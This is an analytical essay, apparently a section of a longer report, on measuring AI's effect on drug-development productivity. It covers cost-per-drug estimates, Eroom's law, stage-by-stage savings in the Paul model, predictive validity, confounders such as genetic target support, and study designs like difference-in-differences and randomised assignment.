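You could also count the diseases that get their first treatment. This comes closest to what many people hope for from AI. In the catalogue that Deep Phenotype cites, about 15,700 diseases have no approved drug. Even if each of the 57 approvals in 2026 had been for a different one of these diseases, covering them all would take about 275 years at that pace, or 28 years at ten times the pace. But the count depends on how finely you divide diseases. Welgemda is a first treatment only if its form of muscular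 dystrophy counts separately from the others, and a researcher who split more diseases by gene would find more first treatments without any patient being better off. A fair count would use a list of diseases drawn up before the drugs arrived.

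## Measuring cost per new drug

Approvals could double just because companies spent twice as much on research. The last of the six measures allows for this by dividing research spending by the number of new drugs. But published figures for the cost of one drug differ nearly threefold. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives both $2.6 billion and about $879 million.

### What goes into the cost

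A full estimate adds up the direct spending on a drug that succeeds, the spending on all the drugs that failed, and the cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited.

The Paul model gives a cost, duration and success rate for each stage. The table multiplies each stage's cost by the number of drugs a company needs at that stage to get one approval. The last column adds the cost of capital at 11% a year, from the middle of each stage to launch.

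| Stage | Cost per drug | Drugs needed per approval | Spending per approval | With cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target to hit | $1m | 24.3 | $24m | $94m |
| Hit to lead | $2.5m | 19.4 | $49m | $166m |
| Lead optimisation | $10m | 14.6 | $146m | $414m |
| Preclinical | $5m | 12.4 | $62m | $150m |
| Phase I | $15m | 8.6 | $128m | $273m |
| Phase II | $40m | 4.6 | $185m | $319m |
| Phase III | $150m | 1.6 | $235m | $314m |
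| Submission to launch | $40m | 1.1 | $44m | $48m |
| Total | $264m | | $873m | $1,778m |

A company whose drugs never failed would spend $264 million on each. Failures add about $610 million and the cost of capital adds about $905 million, so direct spending on the successful drug is 15% of the total.

Human trials and submission account for 68% of the money spent on a new drug, so ProMarket is right about spending when it argues that trials and their failures, not discovery, dominate the cost. But money spent early is tied up longest before it earns a return. When the cost of capital is included, the stages before Phase I make up 46% of the total.

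### Why the estimates differ

The low figure comes from Sertkaya and colleagues, who used public and proprietary data from 2000 to 2018. According to HealthDay's *Mean Cost of Bringing New Drug to U.S. Market Is $879.3 Million* (2024), they estimated direct spending at $172.7 million per drug and the full cost, including failures and the cost of capital, at $879.3 million. The high figure comes from DiMasi and colleagues at Tufts University, who used confidential data from ten drug companies. About $1.4 billion of their $2.6 billion estimate is money spent, and the rest is the cost of capital.

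Part of the gap comes from the source of the data. Sertkaya and colleagues, quoted in Pharmaceutical Commerce (2024), say their estimate of direct cost is about a third of what studies using companies' own figures find. Companies know their costs best, but a high estimate also helps them defend their prices.

Estimates also depend on assumptions about failure rates and the cost of capital. Lowering the cost of capital in the Paul model from 11% to 7% cuts the total from $1.78 billion to $1.37 billion, even though companies spend the same amount. The oncologist Vinay Prasad found a median of $757 million for companies launching their first drug. BioPharma Dive attributes the difference between his figure and a later one to assumed success rates and the cost of capital. Prasad counted the failures in each company's own budget, which leaves out companies that failed before launching a drug.

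A few very expensive drugs can also make the mean cost misleading. If nine drugs cost $500 million each and a tenth costs $5 billion, the median is $500 million and the mean is $950 million. A RAND Corporation study that James (2025) describes found this kind of skew in real data and suggested using the median in debates about prices. The mean is better for measuring a whole industry's productivity, because the industry's total spending includes the expensive drugs.

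Sertkaya's $879 million and the Paul model's $873 million are nearly equal but not comparable, because only Sertkaya's figure includes the cost of capital. To find out whether AI is making drugs cheaper, it's safest to follow one series over time.

### Eroom's law

The longest such series shows costs rising for 60 years. Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, reports that the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. He and three colleagues named the trend in 2012 by spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law of ever-improving computer chips. R&D productivity halved about every nine years, and over 60 years that comes to

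2^(60/9) ≈ 102.

Spending per drug rose over this period, even though approvals didn't fall and research tools improved enormously. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, cite estimates that DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster and that a chemist could make perhaps 800 times as many molecules a year.

The 2012 paper gave four causes. New drugs have to beat a growing stock of good, cheap older ones, which the paper calls the "better than the Beatles" problem. Regulators became more cautious after drug scandals. Companies with high profits tried to solve their problems by spending more. And researchers overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a drug's chances of success in people.

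The first of these causes has clearly grown stronger. Generic drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%. Scannell argues that this pushes companies towards diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which laboratory models are poor. In a 2026 interview, Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he stands by the four causes for the years up to 2010. He now attributes some of the regulators' caution to society's expectations of them, and he thinks companies probably spend less freely than they did.

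Scannell also says in the interview that the trend has "bumped around flat" since 2010. ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026) describes a decade of steady approvals and substantially higher spending, which suggests that productivity has fallen. Both accounts can be right, because approvals rose in the early 2010s and then levelled off, so productivity can look flat if measured from 2010 but falling if measured from 2016.

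Pammolli and colleagues (2020), in *The endless frontier*, found that drug projects failed less often in 2010–2013 than in the decade before, although the improvement in Phase III was not statistically significant. Productivity can stay flat even when fewer projects fail, if each trial costs more. Many of the recent approvals are also for rare diseases, and Scannell notes that the number of eligible patients per new drug has fallen.

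### Choosing the lag

Most of the money behind a drug goes out years before its approval, so the usual calculation matches approvals with earlier spending:

drugs per billion dollars = approvals this year ÷ real spending (in billions) some years earlier.

The lag assumed between spending and approval can reverse the trend in cost per drug. Suppose regulators approve 50 drugs in both 2020 and 2025, and the industry's inflation-adjusted spending was $80 billion in 2010, $75 billion in 2015, and $100 billion in both 2020 and 2025. Between 2020 and 2025, the cost per drug stays at $2 billion with no lag, rises from $1.5 billion to $2 billion with a five-year lag, and falls from $1.6 billion to $1.5 billion with a ten-year lag.

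| Lag | Drugs per billion, 2020 | Drugs per billion, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| 5 years | 0.67 | 0.50 | −25% |
| 10 years | 0.63 | 0.67 | +7% |

A hundredfold fall is too large for any plausible lag to explain. But the trend has been nearly flat since 2010, so someone could make AI appear to be succeeding or failing by choosing a different lag.

In the Paul model, the average dollar is spent a little over six years before launch, so a six-year lag is a reasonable approximation to use by default. Spreading the spending over all thirteen and a half years would be more accurate. Anyone who reports a trend should also show the results for other lags.

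Unless the measure allows for a lag between spending and new drugs, investment in AI looks like waste at first. A company that raises its research budget by 10% in 2026 to pay for AI will immediately get 9% fewer drugs per dollar, however good its future drugs turn out to be. Deloitte's *Weight loss drugs boom drives pharma R&D returns* says that AI has yet to reduce research costs and is "probably one of the contributors" to their rise. This may well be true, but we would expect costs to rise in the early years whether or not AI works.

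### Returns and the weight-loss drugs

Investors care more about what a drug earns than what it costs. They often use the internal rate of return, which is roughly the interest rate a company earns on its research spending. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* estimates this return for 20 of the largest drug companies, using sales forecasts for drugs in late-stage development. The average return rose from 5.9% in 2024 to 7.0% in 2025, the third annual rise in a row.

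Nearly all of that improvement comes from obesity and diabetes drugs that act on the GLP-1 receptor. These drugs account for an estimated 38% of the income Deloitte expects from the late-stage pipeline. Without them, the return fell from 3.8% to 2.9% over the year. The median company's return was 4.0%, barely higher than the year before.

The 2.9% figure understates the industry's return because it leaves out the best drugs, which would make any year look worse. The fall from 3.8% is more informative, since both figures exclude the same class. COVID-19 products caused a similar distortion a few years earlier. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* reports that the return fell from 6.8% in 2021 to 1.2% in 2022, once the most valuable of those products had moved from the pipeline to the market.

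Returns can therefore rise while research gets less efficient. Deloitte's estimate of the average cost of bringing a drug from discovery to launch rose by 20% in 2025, from $2.23 billion to $2.67 billion. Most of the companies in its analysis spent more, and together they had 4.6% fewer late-stage drugs. The estimate includes the cost of failed drugs but apparently not the cost of capital. The Tufts figure on that basis is much lower, at $1.4 billion.

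In 2010 the cost was $1.19 billion. Deloitte says inflation is not the main reason for the increase since then, but US consumer prices rose by nearly half in that time. After adjusting for inflation, the cost rose about 1.5-fold. This comparison is rough because Deloitte also expanded its group from 12 companies to 20.

### Where an improvement saves most

In the Paul model, about 8.5 candidates enter Phase I for each approval. The next table shows the results for 100 candidates when the success rate of one phase at a time increases by ten percentage points. The last column includes the cost of failures and of finding the candidates, but not the cost of capital.

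| Change | Enter Phase II | Enter Phase III | Approvals | Spending per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 18.4 | 11.7 | $873m |
| Phase I success rises from 54% to 64% | 64 | 21.8 | 13.9 | $809m |
| Phase II success rises from 34% to 44% | 54 | 23.8 | 15.1 | $738m |
| Phase III success rises from 70% to 80% | 54 | 18.4 | 13.4 | $769m |

Better Phase I results send ten more drugs into Phase II, where about two thirds of them fail. Each additional approval costs about $464 million, including these trials and the later ones. Better Phase II results add no Phase II trials, and each additional approval costs about $280 million.

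Raising Phase I success to 90% in the Paul model gives only 23% more drugs for the same money, or 33% more if you count the cost of capital, because every extra drug that passes Phase I still has to go through the expensive later trials. That gain is much smaller than a common claim about AI drugs suggests. Dubach, a blogger, says the higher overall success rate that BCG's researchers projected from AI drugs' Phase I results "would roughly double R&D productivity".

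The benefit also depends on why more drugs pass. A company that passes 75 of the 100 just by being lenient pays for 21 extra Phase II trials that produce no more approvals, so its spending per approval rises to $945 million.

You can use the same model to compare cheaper research with fewer failures. This table shows how much a company saves per approval by cutting either the cost or the failure rate of a single stage by a fifth:

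| Stage | Saving from 20% lower cost | Saving from 20% fewer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Target to hit | $5m | $1m |
| Hit to lead | $10m | $5m |
| Lead optimisation | $29m | $7m |
| Preclinical | $12m | $23m |
| Phase I | $26m | $60m |
| Phase II | $37m | $166m |
| Phase III | $47m | $65m |
| Submission to launch | $9m | $17m |

Reducing failures in Phase II saves more money than cutting the cost of all human trials and submissions by 20%. In the first three stages, however, cutting costs saves more than reducing failures, as Szalay also concludes in an essay for the OECD. He says that cutting failures by a fifth at every step would halve the cost of a project, but in the Paul model it would save a third of the spending, or 39% when the cost of capital is included.

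Speed affects cost per drug less than failure rates do. Making Phase II a fifth shorter would save about $64 million in capital costs, while a fifth fewer failures would save about $396 million, including capital costs. But cost per drug leaves out the value of earlier sales. McKinsey's *Operational excellence in biopharma research and early development* estimates that getting drugs into trials nine to twelve months sooner could be worth over $400 million to a company that starts trials of three to five new drugs a year.

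These results agree with *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (Bender and Cortés-Ciriano, 2021), which calculated how improvements at each stage would affect the whole process and concluded that success in clinical trials matters more than speed or cost. Bender also led a 2026 Perspective in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, with Scannell and Shaywitz among the co-authors. According to Shaywitz, it compared equivalent improvements in speed, cost and success, and found that improvements around Phase II had the most effect.

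The ranking depends on how improvements are compared, though. Phase II ranks first above partly because it has so many failures to remove. If each phase's success rate instead rose by a fifth of its current level, the improvement in Phase III would save the most, $138 million compared with $99 million for Phase II, because by Phase III the company has already paid for nearly everything.

Scannell's deeper objection is that such models treat the phases as independent. But a better decision before Phase I changes which drugs reach Phase II, and therefore the later success rates. *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology* extends the Paul model to account for this by tracking how good the candidates are and how good the decisions about them are. This puts the focus on the tests companies use to choose their candidates.

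### Better tests or more tests

Scannell and Bosley give each candidate two scores, one on a laboratory test and one for how well it would work in patients. Predictive validity is the correlation between them. It would be 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. If both scores follow a bell curve and you measure them in standard deviations from the average, then

expected score in patients = correlation × score on the test.

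In *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues work through a case in which one candidate in 1,000 is good enough to become a drug. To be good enough, a candidate must score at least 3.1 in patients.

| | Correlation | Candidates tested for each one chosen | Average test score of those chosen | Expected score in patients | Chance of being good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
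| Starting point | 0.4 | 10,000 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 5% |
| Better test | 0.5 | 10,000 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 10% |
| More candidates | 0.4 | 400,000 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 10% |

Raising the correlation by 0.1 helps as much as testing 40 times as many candidates. Very high scores are so rare that this much extra testing raises the top candidates' scores by only a fifth, and when the test is weak, much of a high score is due to luck.

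A gain of 0.1 can offset a hundredfold increase in screening, the figure people often quote from this result, but the amount varies. Scannell and Bosley found that 0.1 was worth more than a tenfold increase under most of the conditions they tried, and sometimes as much as a hundredfold one. It is worth even more when the test is very poor. In the example above, going from 0.2 to 0.3 would match testing thousands of times as many candidates. Extra screening helps most when the test is already good and good candidates are very rare.

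Antibiotics offer a real example. In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk tested probably no more than several hundred dyes on infected mice and found the first sulfa drug. Decades later, GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 screens of up to 500,000 compounds each against single bacterial proteins and found no broad-spectrum drug worth testing in people. Scannell and colleagues calculate that the best of 200 compounds on a test with a correlation of 0.8 is more likely to work than the best of ten million on a test with a correlation of 0.2. They acknowledge that the later researchers were looking for something harder to find and may have had unsuitable compounds. Nobody measured the correlation for the mouse test or the protein screens, so this example can't prove the theory.

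This lack of measurement is the main weakness of the argument. To measure a test's correlation properly, researchers would have to give patients a representative sample of candidates, including those the test rejected. That would be neither ethical nor affordable, but they can measure the correlation partly by running drugs with known effects through the test. A company that says its AI has better predictive validity should be able to show results from this kind of check.

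AI could make testing better or allow more of it. Software that screens billions of molecules against a poor model of a disease allows more testing, but Scannell told Lubroth that this "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He is much more hopeful about companies that start with good human data and use AI to do more with it.

### Would cheaper attempts be enough?

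Optimists can reply that AI doesn't need to improve the odds of success if it makes each attempt cheap. DrugBaron (2013) made a version of this argument before the current AI boom, saying that companies should cut the cost of each project but that cutting the number of projects does harm. He said the industry preferred to talk about success rates because cutting costs was less palatable.

If AI halved the cost of everything before Phase I, the same money would produce 1.2 times as many drugs in the Paul model, or 1.3 times as many when the cost of capital is included. If all that work were free, the figures would be 1.5 and 1.9. These gains are worthwhile but limited, because each additional candidate needs its own trials. DrugBaron's argument is stronger if it also covers trials, since halving the cost of every stage would double the number of drugs per dollar.

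Cheaper candidates also have to be as good as the old ones. The gain from halving early costs would disappear if Phase II success fell from 34% to 26%. Success could easily fall that far if companies used the savings to test ideas they would once have rejected.

Trying more drugs helps most when they fail for different reasons. Ten drugs that each have an independent 8% chance of success have a 57% chance of producing at least one medicine, but if all ten act on the same wrong target, the chance is close to zero. *Costs and causes of oncology drug attrition* (Jentzsch, Osipenko and colleagues, 2023) examines a similar case, in which companies developed a series of cancer drugs that block the insulin-like growth factor-1 receptor and none won approval for cancer.

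Failed drugs can still be useful. One of those drugs, teprotumumab, later became a treatment for thyroid eye disease. Chicago Booth's *Why New Drugs Are Worth Pursuing Even When They Fail* describes a model that counts what companies learn from failed projects as part of the projects' value. The Paul model counts a failed drug as a pure loss, so it somewhat understates the case for more attempts.

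Cheaper discovery would also change how companies behave. Scannell points to cancer research, where high prices have attracted so much investment that companies now pursue a limited set of targets with many candidates, which has arguably raised the failure rate. If AI makes candidates abundant, he expects similar gold rushes, with much of the profit going to whoever controls the remaining bottlenecks. Hospitals that can run complicated trials are one likely bottleneck. If they raised their prices as demand grew, they would capture some of the money saved in the laboratory, and the cost per new drug would fall by less than these calculations suggest.

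## Separating AI's effect from other causes

If the cost per new drug started to fall, AI would be only one possible explanation, because drug companies have improved sharply before for other reasons. At AstraZeneca, the share of drug candidates that got through Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

Between these periods AstraZeneca changed how it chose projects. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) describes the review that led to its "5R" framework, under which teams check that a project has the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. If AstraZeneca had also bought an AI system in 2011, it could have accurately announced that success rates rose almost fivefold after it adopted AI, and most readers would have credited AI.

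Even the framework may not explain all of the improvement. AstraZeneca changed many things at once, including how it validated targets, selected patients and assessed safety. *Six decades of evidence* points out that its record therefore can't show how much any one of them contributed. The company also started from a low point (PharmaTimes' *What goes up…* cites an industry average of 6%), and a company with unusually bad results will often recover somewhat whatever it does. According to BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018), the data cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, so the company might not do as well with new biology.

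The dates raise another doubt. In the Paul model, a drug takes seven and a half years to get from candidate to the end of Phase III, so one that finished at the end of 2016 would have become a candidate in mid-2009. PharmaTimes dates the framework to 2010, which is too late to have affected the choice of target for most drugs finishing Phase III in those years, though it could have helped AstraZeneca stop weak projects or choose better patients for late trials. The same check is useful before crediting AI with a result, because AI can't have improved a decision the company made before it started using AI.

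A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean more medicines. If 4% of candidates get through Phase III, a company needs 100 candidates to produce four drugs, but at 19% it needs only 21. A company that reached the higher rate and cut its candidates by four fifths would end up with no more drugs than before, though it would spend far less on failures.

### Targets backed by human genetics

Human genetics is the best-documented alternative to AI as an explanation for better success rates. A target has genetic support if natural variants of its gene affect people's risk of the disease. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) estimates that drugs whose targets have this support are 2.6 times as likely to get from clinical trials to approval. The advantage varies with the disease and the trial phase, and it is larger when researchers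 are more confident about which gene is responsible. For diseases caused by a single gene, Deep Phenotype gives the ratio as 3.7.

An advantage this large from genetic support could easily be mistaken for an effect of AI. Suppose 60% of AI companies' programmes have genetic support, compared with 20% at other companies, and AI contributes nothing. If 8% of programmes without support succeed, about 21% of those with it will. The AI companies' overall success rate would then be 15.7%, about one and a half times the others' 10.6%.

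The 2.6 figure also has problems, because it comes from comparing past programmes. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* notes that earlier analyses of this kind included drugs that companies had not chosen for genetic reasons, so it is unclear how much a company would gain by using genetics to choose. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) tested whether genetic evidence predicted later successes and found that it did for single-gene conditions.

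Drugs still in trials cause a different problem. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* applies Minikel and colleagues' approach to 37,377 pairs of targets and diseases, excluding cancer, and groups drugs still in trials with those that failed. Newer programmes are more likely to be in trials. If they are also more likely to have genetic support, the method would underestimate the benefit of that support.

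Adjusting for genetic support can also remove part of AI's real effect. If a company used software to identify the responsible gene and chose a better target as a result, some of the improvement is due to AI. The adjustment is fair only if scientists would have chosen the same target from the genetic data without AI.

### Other changes in the industry

Several other changes could raise or lower the measures at the same time as AI:

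| Cause | Evidence | Measures it can distort |
|---|---|---|
| New drug types | 12 of the FDA's 58 novel products in 2025 came from the centre for vaccines, blood products, and cell and gene therapies | Approvals, new targets, development time |
| China's growth | 30 of the 79 medicines first launched in 2025 went on sale only in China | Launches, number of candidates |
| Faster regulatory routes | Expedited drugs took a median of 7.0 years from first human trials to approval, and others 8.3 | Development time, approvals |
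| Funding cycles | Companies dropped 22% of failed late-stage drugs for commercial or other reasons | Success rates, new targets |
| More cancer drugs | About 4% of cancer drugs get from Phase I to approval | Success rates, development time |
| More rare-disease drugs | More than 650 therapies have reached patients since the US introduced incentives in 1983 | Approvals, cost per drug |

New types of drugs can increase approvals while slowing down trials. A gene therapy may treat a disease that no pill can, but only specialised hospitals can give some of these treatments, which makes trials slower. If AI speeds up the running of trials, this delay could mask the gain.

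China affects the number of drug candidates companies hold, as well as the number of launches. IQVIA reports that deals linked to China reached a record in 2025. A Western company that licenses a Chinese molecule gains a candidate as soon as it signs the contract. If it also uses AI, its growing list of candidates may look like the result of faster research.

Regulatory routes probably explain only modest changes in speed. If the share of drugs on expedited routes rose from 50% to 80%, the 1.3-year difference in the table would shorten average development time by about five months, assuming the medians are close to the averages. The shift would also bring some approvals forward, temporarily raising the number of approvals.

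Funding can also change success rates, though less obviously. IQVIA describes dropping the least attractive projects as a necessary part of managing research, and how many a company drops depends partly on its budget. In the Paul model, 54 of 100 drugs pass Phase I and 34% of those pass Phase II. If a company short of money dropped the ten weakest of the 54 before Phase II, its Phase I rate would fall to 44%. If only one of those ten would have passed Phase II, the Phase II rate would rise to 39%. A funding shortage could therefore make it look as if AI had improved efficacy, even though none of the drugs was any better.

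A shift in the mix of diseases can hide better success rates, just as it can hide faster enrolment. If 4.1% of cancer drugs and 10% of other drugs succeed, and cancer's share of programmes rises from 30% to 50%, the overall success rate falls from 8.2% to 7.1%. A 17% relative improvement in every disease would only bring the overall rate back to 8.2%.

Drugs for rare diseases can move other measures in the opposite direction, because their trials usually need fewer patients. Santoro (2026), writing in ProMarket, describes the US incentives for these drugs, which include a tax credit for trials and a period of protection from competition. He warns that cheap AI-generated candidates could make it easier for companies to exploit the incentives by splitting a common disease into rare ones. In that case AI would help increase approvals, but patients might gain little.

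### Four ways to estimate AI's effect

Researchers have four main ways to separate AI's effect from all this. The table puts the weakest first.

| Method | Assumption | Data needed | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | Nothing else that matters changed | The same measure, counted the same way, before and after | Something else did change, as at AstraZeneca |
| Matched programmes | Programmes that look alike differ only in their use of AI | Target, disease, drug type, start date and result for each programme | AI companies also have safer targets, better staff or more money |
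| Staggered adoption | Without AI, adopters and non-adopters would have followed the same trend | Adoption dates and several years of results on each side of them | Companies adopt AI when they are already changing |
| Random assignment | Chance decides which projects get AI, and the others do without | A list of all projects at the start, and results for each one | Staff use AI on the other projects too, or there are too few projects |

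IQVIA found that AI-enabled programmes passed Phase I more often than others, using a loose form of matching. It matched companies by size, which was worth doing because size can affect success rates. Knowledge Portal describes a study in which smaller companies did better in Phases I and II and large ones did better in Phase III. But IQVIA doesn't report matching by disease or genetic support, so differences in either could explain the gap, as could familiar targets.

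Programmes classed as non-AI may also have used some AI. Reuters' *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials, regulatory submissions* reports that GSK saved about £8 million by using AI in late-stage trials of its asthma drug Exdensur, and that the biotech company Genmab plans to use Claude to analyse trial data and write reports. Few people would call Exdensur an AI drug. Such help probably has little effect on whether a drug passes Phase I, but it matters a lot for comparisons of speed and cost.

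IQVIA's comparison is good evidence that AI-enabled programmes at small companies have done better in Phase I, but weak evidence that AI is the reason. More data of the same kind wouldn't fully solve this. IQVIA says early adoption is showing up in small companies built around AI, and these companies have no record from before they used it. Studies of staggered adoption need companies that worked without AI for years and then adopted it at a known date.

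### A worked example of staggered adoption

Researchers usually analyse staggered adoption with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at companies that did not adopt AI from the change at those that did. In this invented example, one group of companies adopts AI at the end of 2022 and the other never does. The table gives the number of new candidates each group produces in a year.

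| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 | Change, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that adopt AI | 16 | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Companies that do not | 8 | 10 | 15 | +5 |

A before-and-after comparison would credit AI with ten extra candidates a year. The difference-in-differences estimate is half that:

(30 − 20) − (15 − 10) = 5.

This estimate assumes that, without AI, both groups would have added the same number of candidates. If they would instead have grown by the same percentage, AI had no effect, because both grew by 50%. Before adoption, from 2019 to 2022, both groups grew by 25%, but one added four candidates and the other two. Equal percentage growth therefore fits better, and the best estimate of AI's effect is zero.

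In their AlphaFold study, Hill and Stein assumed that, without AlphaFold, the number of papers on proteins with and without known structures would have grown by the same percentage. Expecting both groups to gain the same number of papers each year was unrealistic, because proteins with known structures already had at least nine times as many. The two groups had followed similar trends in the years before AlphaFold, which supports the assumption of equal percentage growth.

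Comparisons can also mislead when companies adopt AI at different times and its benefit grows with use. Suppose AI raises a company's yearly output by one candidate with each year of use, and one company adopts it at the start of 2022 and another at the start of 2025. In 2025 both produce one more candidate than the year before, so an analyst comparing the late adopter with the early one will conclude that AI did nothing for the late one. New adopters should be compared only with companies that have not yet adopted AI.

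### Assigning AI at random

A company that didn't have enough AI specialists for every project could hold a lottery, which would avoid most of these problems.

Suppose it has 40 new projects, gives AI to 20 of them, and measures the time each takes to reach a candidate. If these times have a standard deviation of 12 months, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

12 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 3.8 months.

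A study of 40 projects would have an 80% chance of detecting a time saving of 11 months, which is about 2.8 times the standard error. That would be enough to test claims as large as Insilico's, of well over a year saved, but not to detect a saving of three months. Measuring an effect on Phase II success would take far longer and require hundreds of drugs from many companies.

Keeping AI out of the other 20 projects would be difficult. Scientists may use a chatbot on their own or apply what a colleague learned from an AI project, and the comparison would then understate AI's effect. Assigning whole teams instead of single projects would reduce this problem, but the result would be less precise because there would be fewer independent units to compare. No drug company seems to have published a trial like this.

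### What studies of drug companies have found

Lou and Wu (2021), in *AI on Drugs*, used a weaker method than random assignment but covered far more companies. Their data covered 2,043 biotech and drug companies from 2010 to 2019, 644 of which had some AI capability. They measured this capability from AI-related patents and job advertisements, then tested whether a company produced more new preclinical candidates when its capability was higher. They controlled for lasting differences between companies, changes that affected all companies in the same year, and each company's size, age, patents and research spending.

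Lou and Wu found that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI capability was associated with 3% more drug candidates. The gain was clearest for drugs that worked by known mechanisms and for molecules of medium novelty. They found no significant gain for close copies of existing drugs or for the most novel molecules. Most of the benefit from AI staff came from people who also knew about drug development.

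Most companies had no new candidates in most years, so Lou and Wu added one to each count before taking its logarithm. The 3% is therefore a rise in this adjusted count, which for a company with no new candidates equals 0.03 of a candidate. For companies that rarely produce any, that could be a proportional gain much larger than 3%, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

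Successful companies may also simply have had more money to spend on AI. Lou and Wu tried to rule this out using patent citations. A drug company that cites patents from AI-using firms in other industries probably has easier access to AI knowledge. Lou and Wu assumed that these links would not help it discover drugs in any other way. The results were similar. But a company that learns from technology firms may also be better at using data generally, so the assumption is doubtful.

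An earlier version of the study, *Artificial Intelligence and Drug Innovation*, found no change in the number of drugs the FDA approved, and suggested that most of the extra compounds had not proved effective. That conclusion was premature, since most candidates from the 2010s had not had time to reach approval. Even the 2021 version stops before AlphaFold 2 and ChatGPT came out, so it can't show what current AI does.

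In *How Does AI Change Drug Development?*, Kwon, Park and Lee also measure AI capability from job advertisements, but they look at the next stage, counting the clinical trials that companies start. They find no significant overall effect. Companies with more AI capability started more trials that refined existing work, mainly in the early phases, but not more trials of new drugs, and the study detected no effect in Phase III. The number of trials started measures activity, though, so a company that used AI to drop bad drugs earlier might start fewer trials and still be doing better.

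Together, these two studies suggest that AI has helped companies do more early work on familiar biology. Both measure which skills companies tried to hire for, not how much their scientists used AI.

### When every company uses AI

Comparing programmes that use AI with those that don't gets harder as AI spreads. Suppose AI raises Phase II success from 30% to 40%. If half of the programmes in the "non-AI" group use it without saying so, that group's rate will be 35%, and the measured benefit will be five points instead of ten. Once every programme uses AI, the measured benefit will be zero, however much AI helps.

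One solution is to compare things that AI affects to different degrees. Hill and Stein did this with 546,646 proteins. Everyone could use AlphaFold's predictions, but they were most useful for proteins whose structures nobody had solved. Hill and Stein liken the design to a study of barbed wire. Nearly all farmers adopted it, but those with little woodland gained more because they could not easily build wooden fences.

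They also checked whether AlphaFold caused the extra basic research on unsolved proteins. By 2024, papers on these proteins were about 50% more likely to cite the main AlphaFold papers than papers on solved proteins were. AlphaFold's database leaves out proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids, so in a second test they compared these with slightly longer proteins. Research grew faster on the longer ones, but the estimates for 2024 ranged from a twofold to a 200-fold increase. This test supports the direction of the main result but gives almost no information about its size.

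AlphaFold's predictions are better for well-studied proteins, which might have attracted more research even without AlphaFold. When Mohnen and Gans compared proteins that AlphaFold predicts well with those it predicts poorly, they therefore let proteins with different histories follow different trends after AlphaFold's release.

*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) extends the idea to companies. It ranks them by the share of their payroll that, before November 2022, went to occupations whose work generative AI can do. It then estimates the gain per user by dividing the difference in productivity growth between groups by the difference in AI use. If more exposed companies grew by two percentage points more and their rate of AI use was 20 points higher, the implied gain for each company using AI would be

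0.02 ÷ 0.20 = 10%.

The estimate is wrong if exposed companies grew faster for some other reason, such as a change in demand after the pandemic. It also becomes unreliable once nearly every company uses AI, because the divisor gets close to zero. You can still compare companies by exposure without dividing, but none of these designs can detect a benefit that all companies share equally.

Registering AI use at the start of each drug programme would help with several of these problems. The company would record the date, the target, any genetic evidence for the target, and the steps where it planned to use AI, then update the record if its plans changed. A registry could keep the details sealed for a few years to protect trade secrets. Companies could no longer add the AI label after a drug succeeded or remove it after a failure, and abandoned programmes would still be counted.

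Registration would also show how much AI each programme used. Researchers could give each programme one of the five grades used for the drugs above, then compare programmes in which AI chose the target with those in which it only assisted. They still wouldn't have a group without AI, but companies could create a substitute comparison group by choosing at random which projects get each new tool first. That would measure the benefit of better AI, though not of AI as a whole.

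### Why productivity figures don't show AI yet

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. According to Shaywitz, Bender and colleagues make the same observation about AI in drug companies in their 2026 Perspective. They describe the evidence that AI has had a clinically relevant impact as disappointingly limited.

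Their explanation, like Koller's, is that AI mostly improves the wrong things. Much of the work goes into finding molecules that bind to a target. Public databases already list more than a million active molecules, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. A model that finds more such molecules can set records on technical tests without making the next drug more likely to work. Bender and colleagues want companies to judge a model by whether it improves decisions, such as which compound to advance or which project to stop.

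Scannell told Lubroth that tools such as DNA sequencing and recombinant proteins didn't reverse Eroom's law, so anyone who expects AI to do so should explain what makes it different. One possible answer is that those tools each improved a few steps in drug development, whereas AI can help with nearly all of them. But that matters only if AI helps with the steps where most drugs fail.

The main reply is that new technologies pay off only after companies reorganise around them, which takes time. Shaywitz accepts part of this. He and Subha Madhavan of Pfizer have argued that companies generally have to change how they work to get the full value of a new tool. Lou and Wu's finding about staff who know both AI and drug development also supports this view.

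Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, found that among Chinese listed companies between 2016 and 2022, AI capability raised productivity more in fields whose technology was already well integrated with AI. They argue that early efforts in drug discovery disappointed because biomedical data was fragmented and hard to get. They also cite US census data in which companies' productivity fell by 2% after they adopted AI, which fits the idea that AI lowers productivity before raising it.

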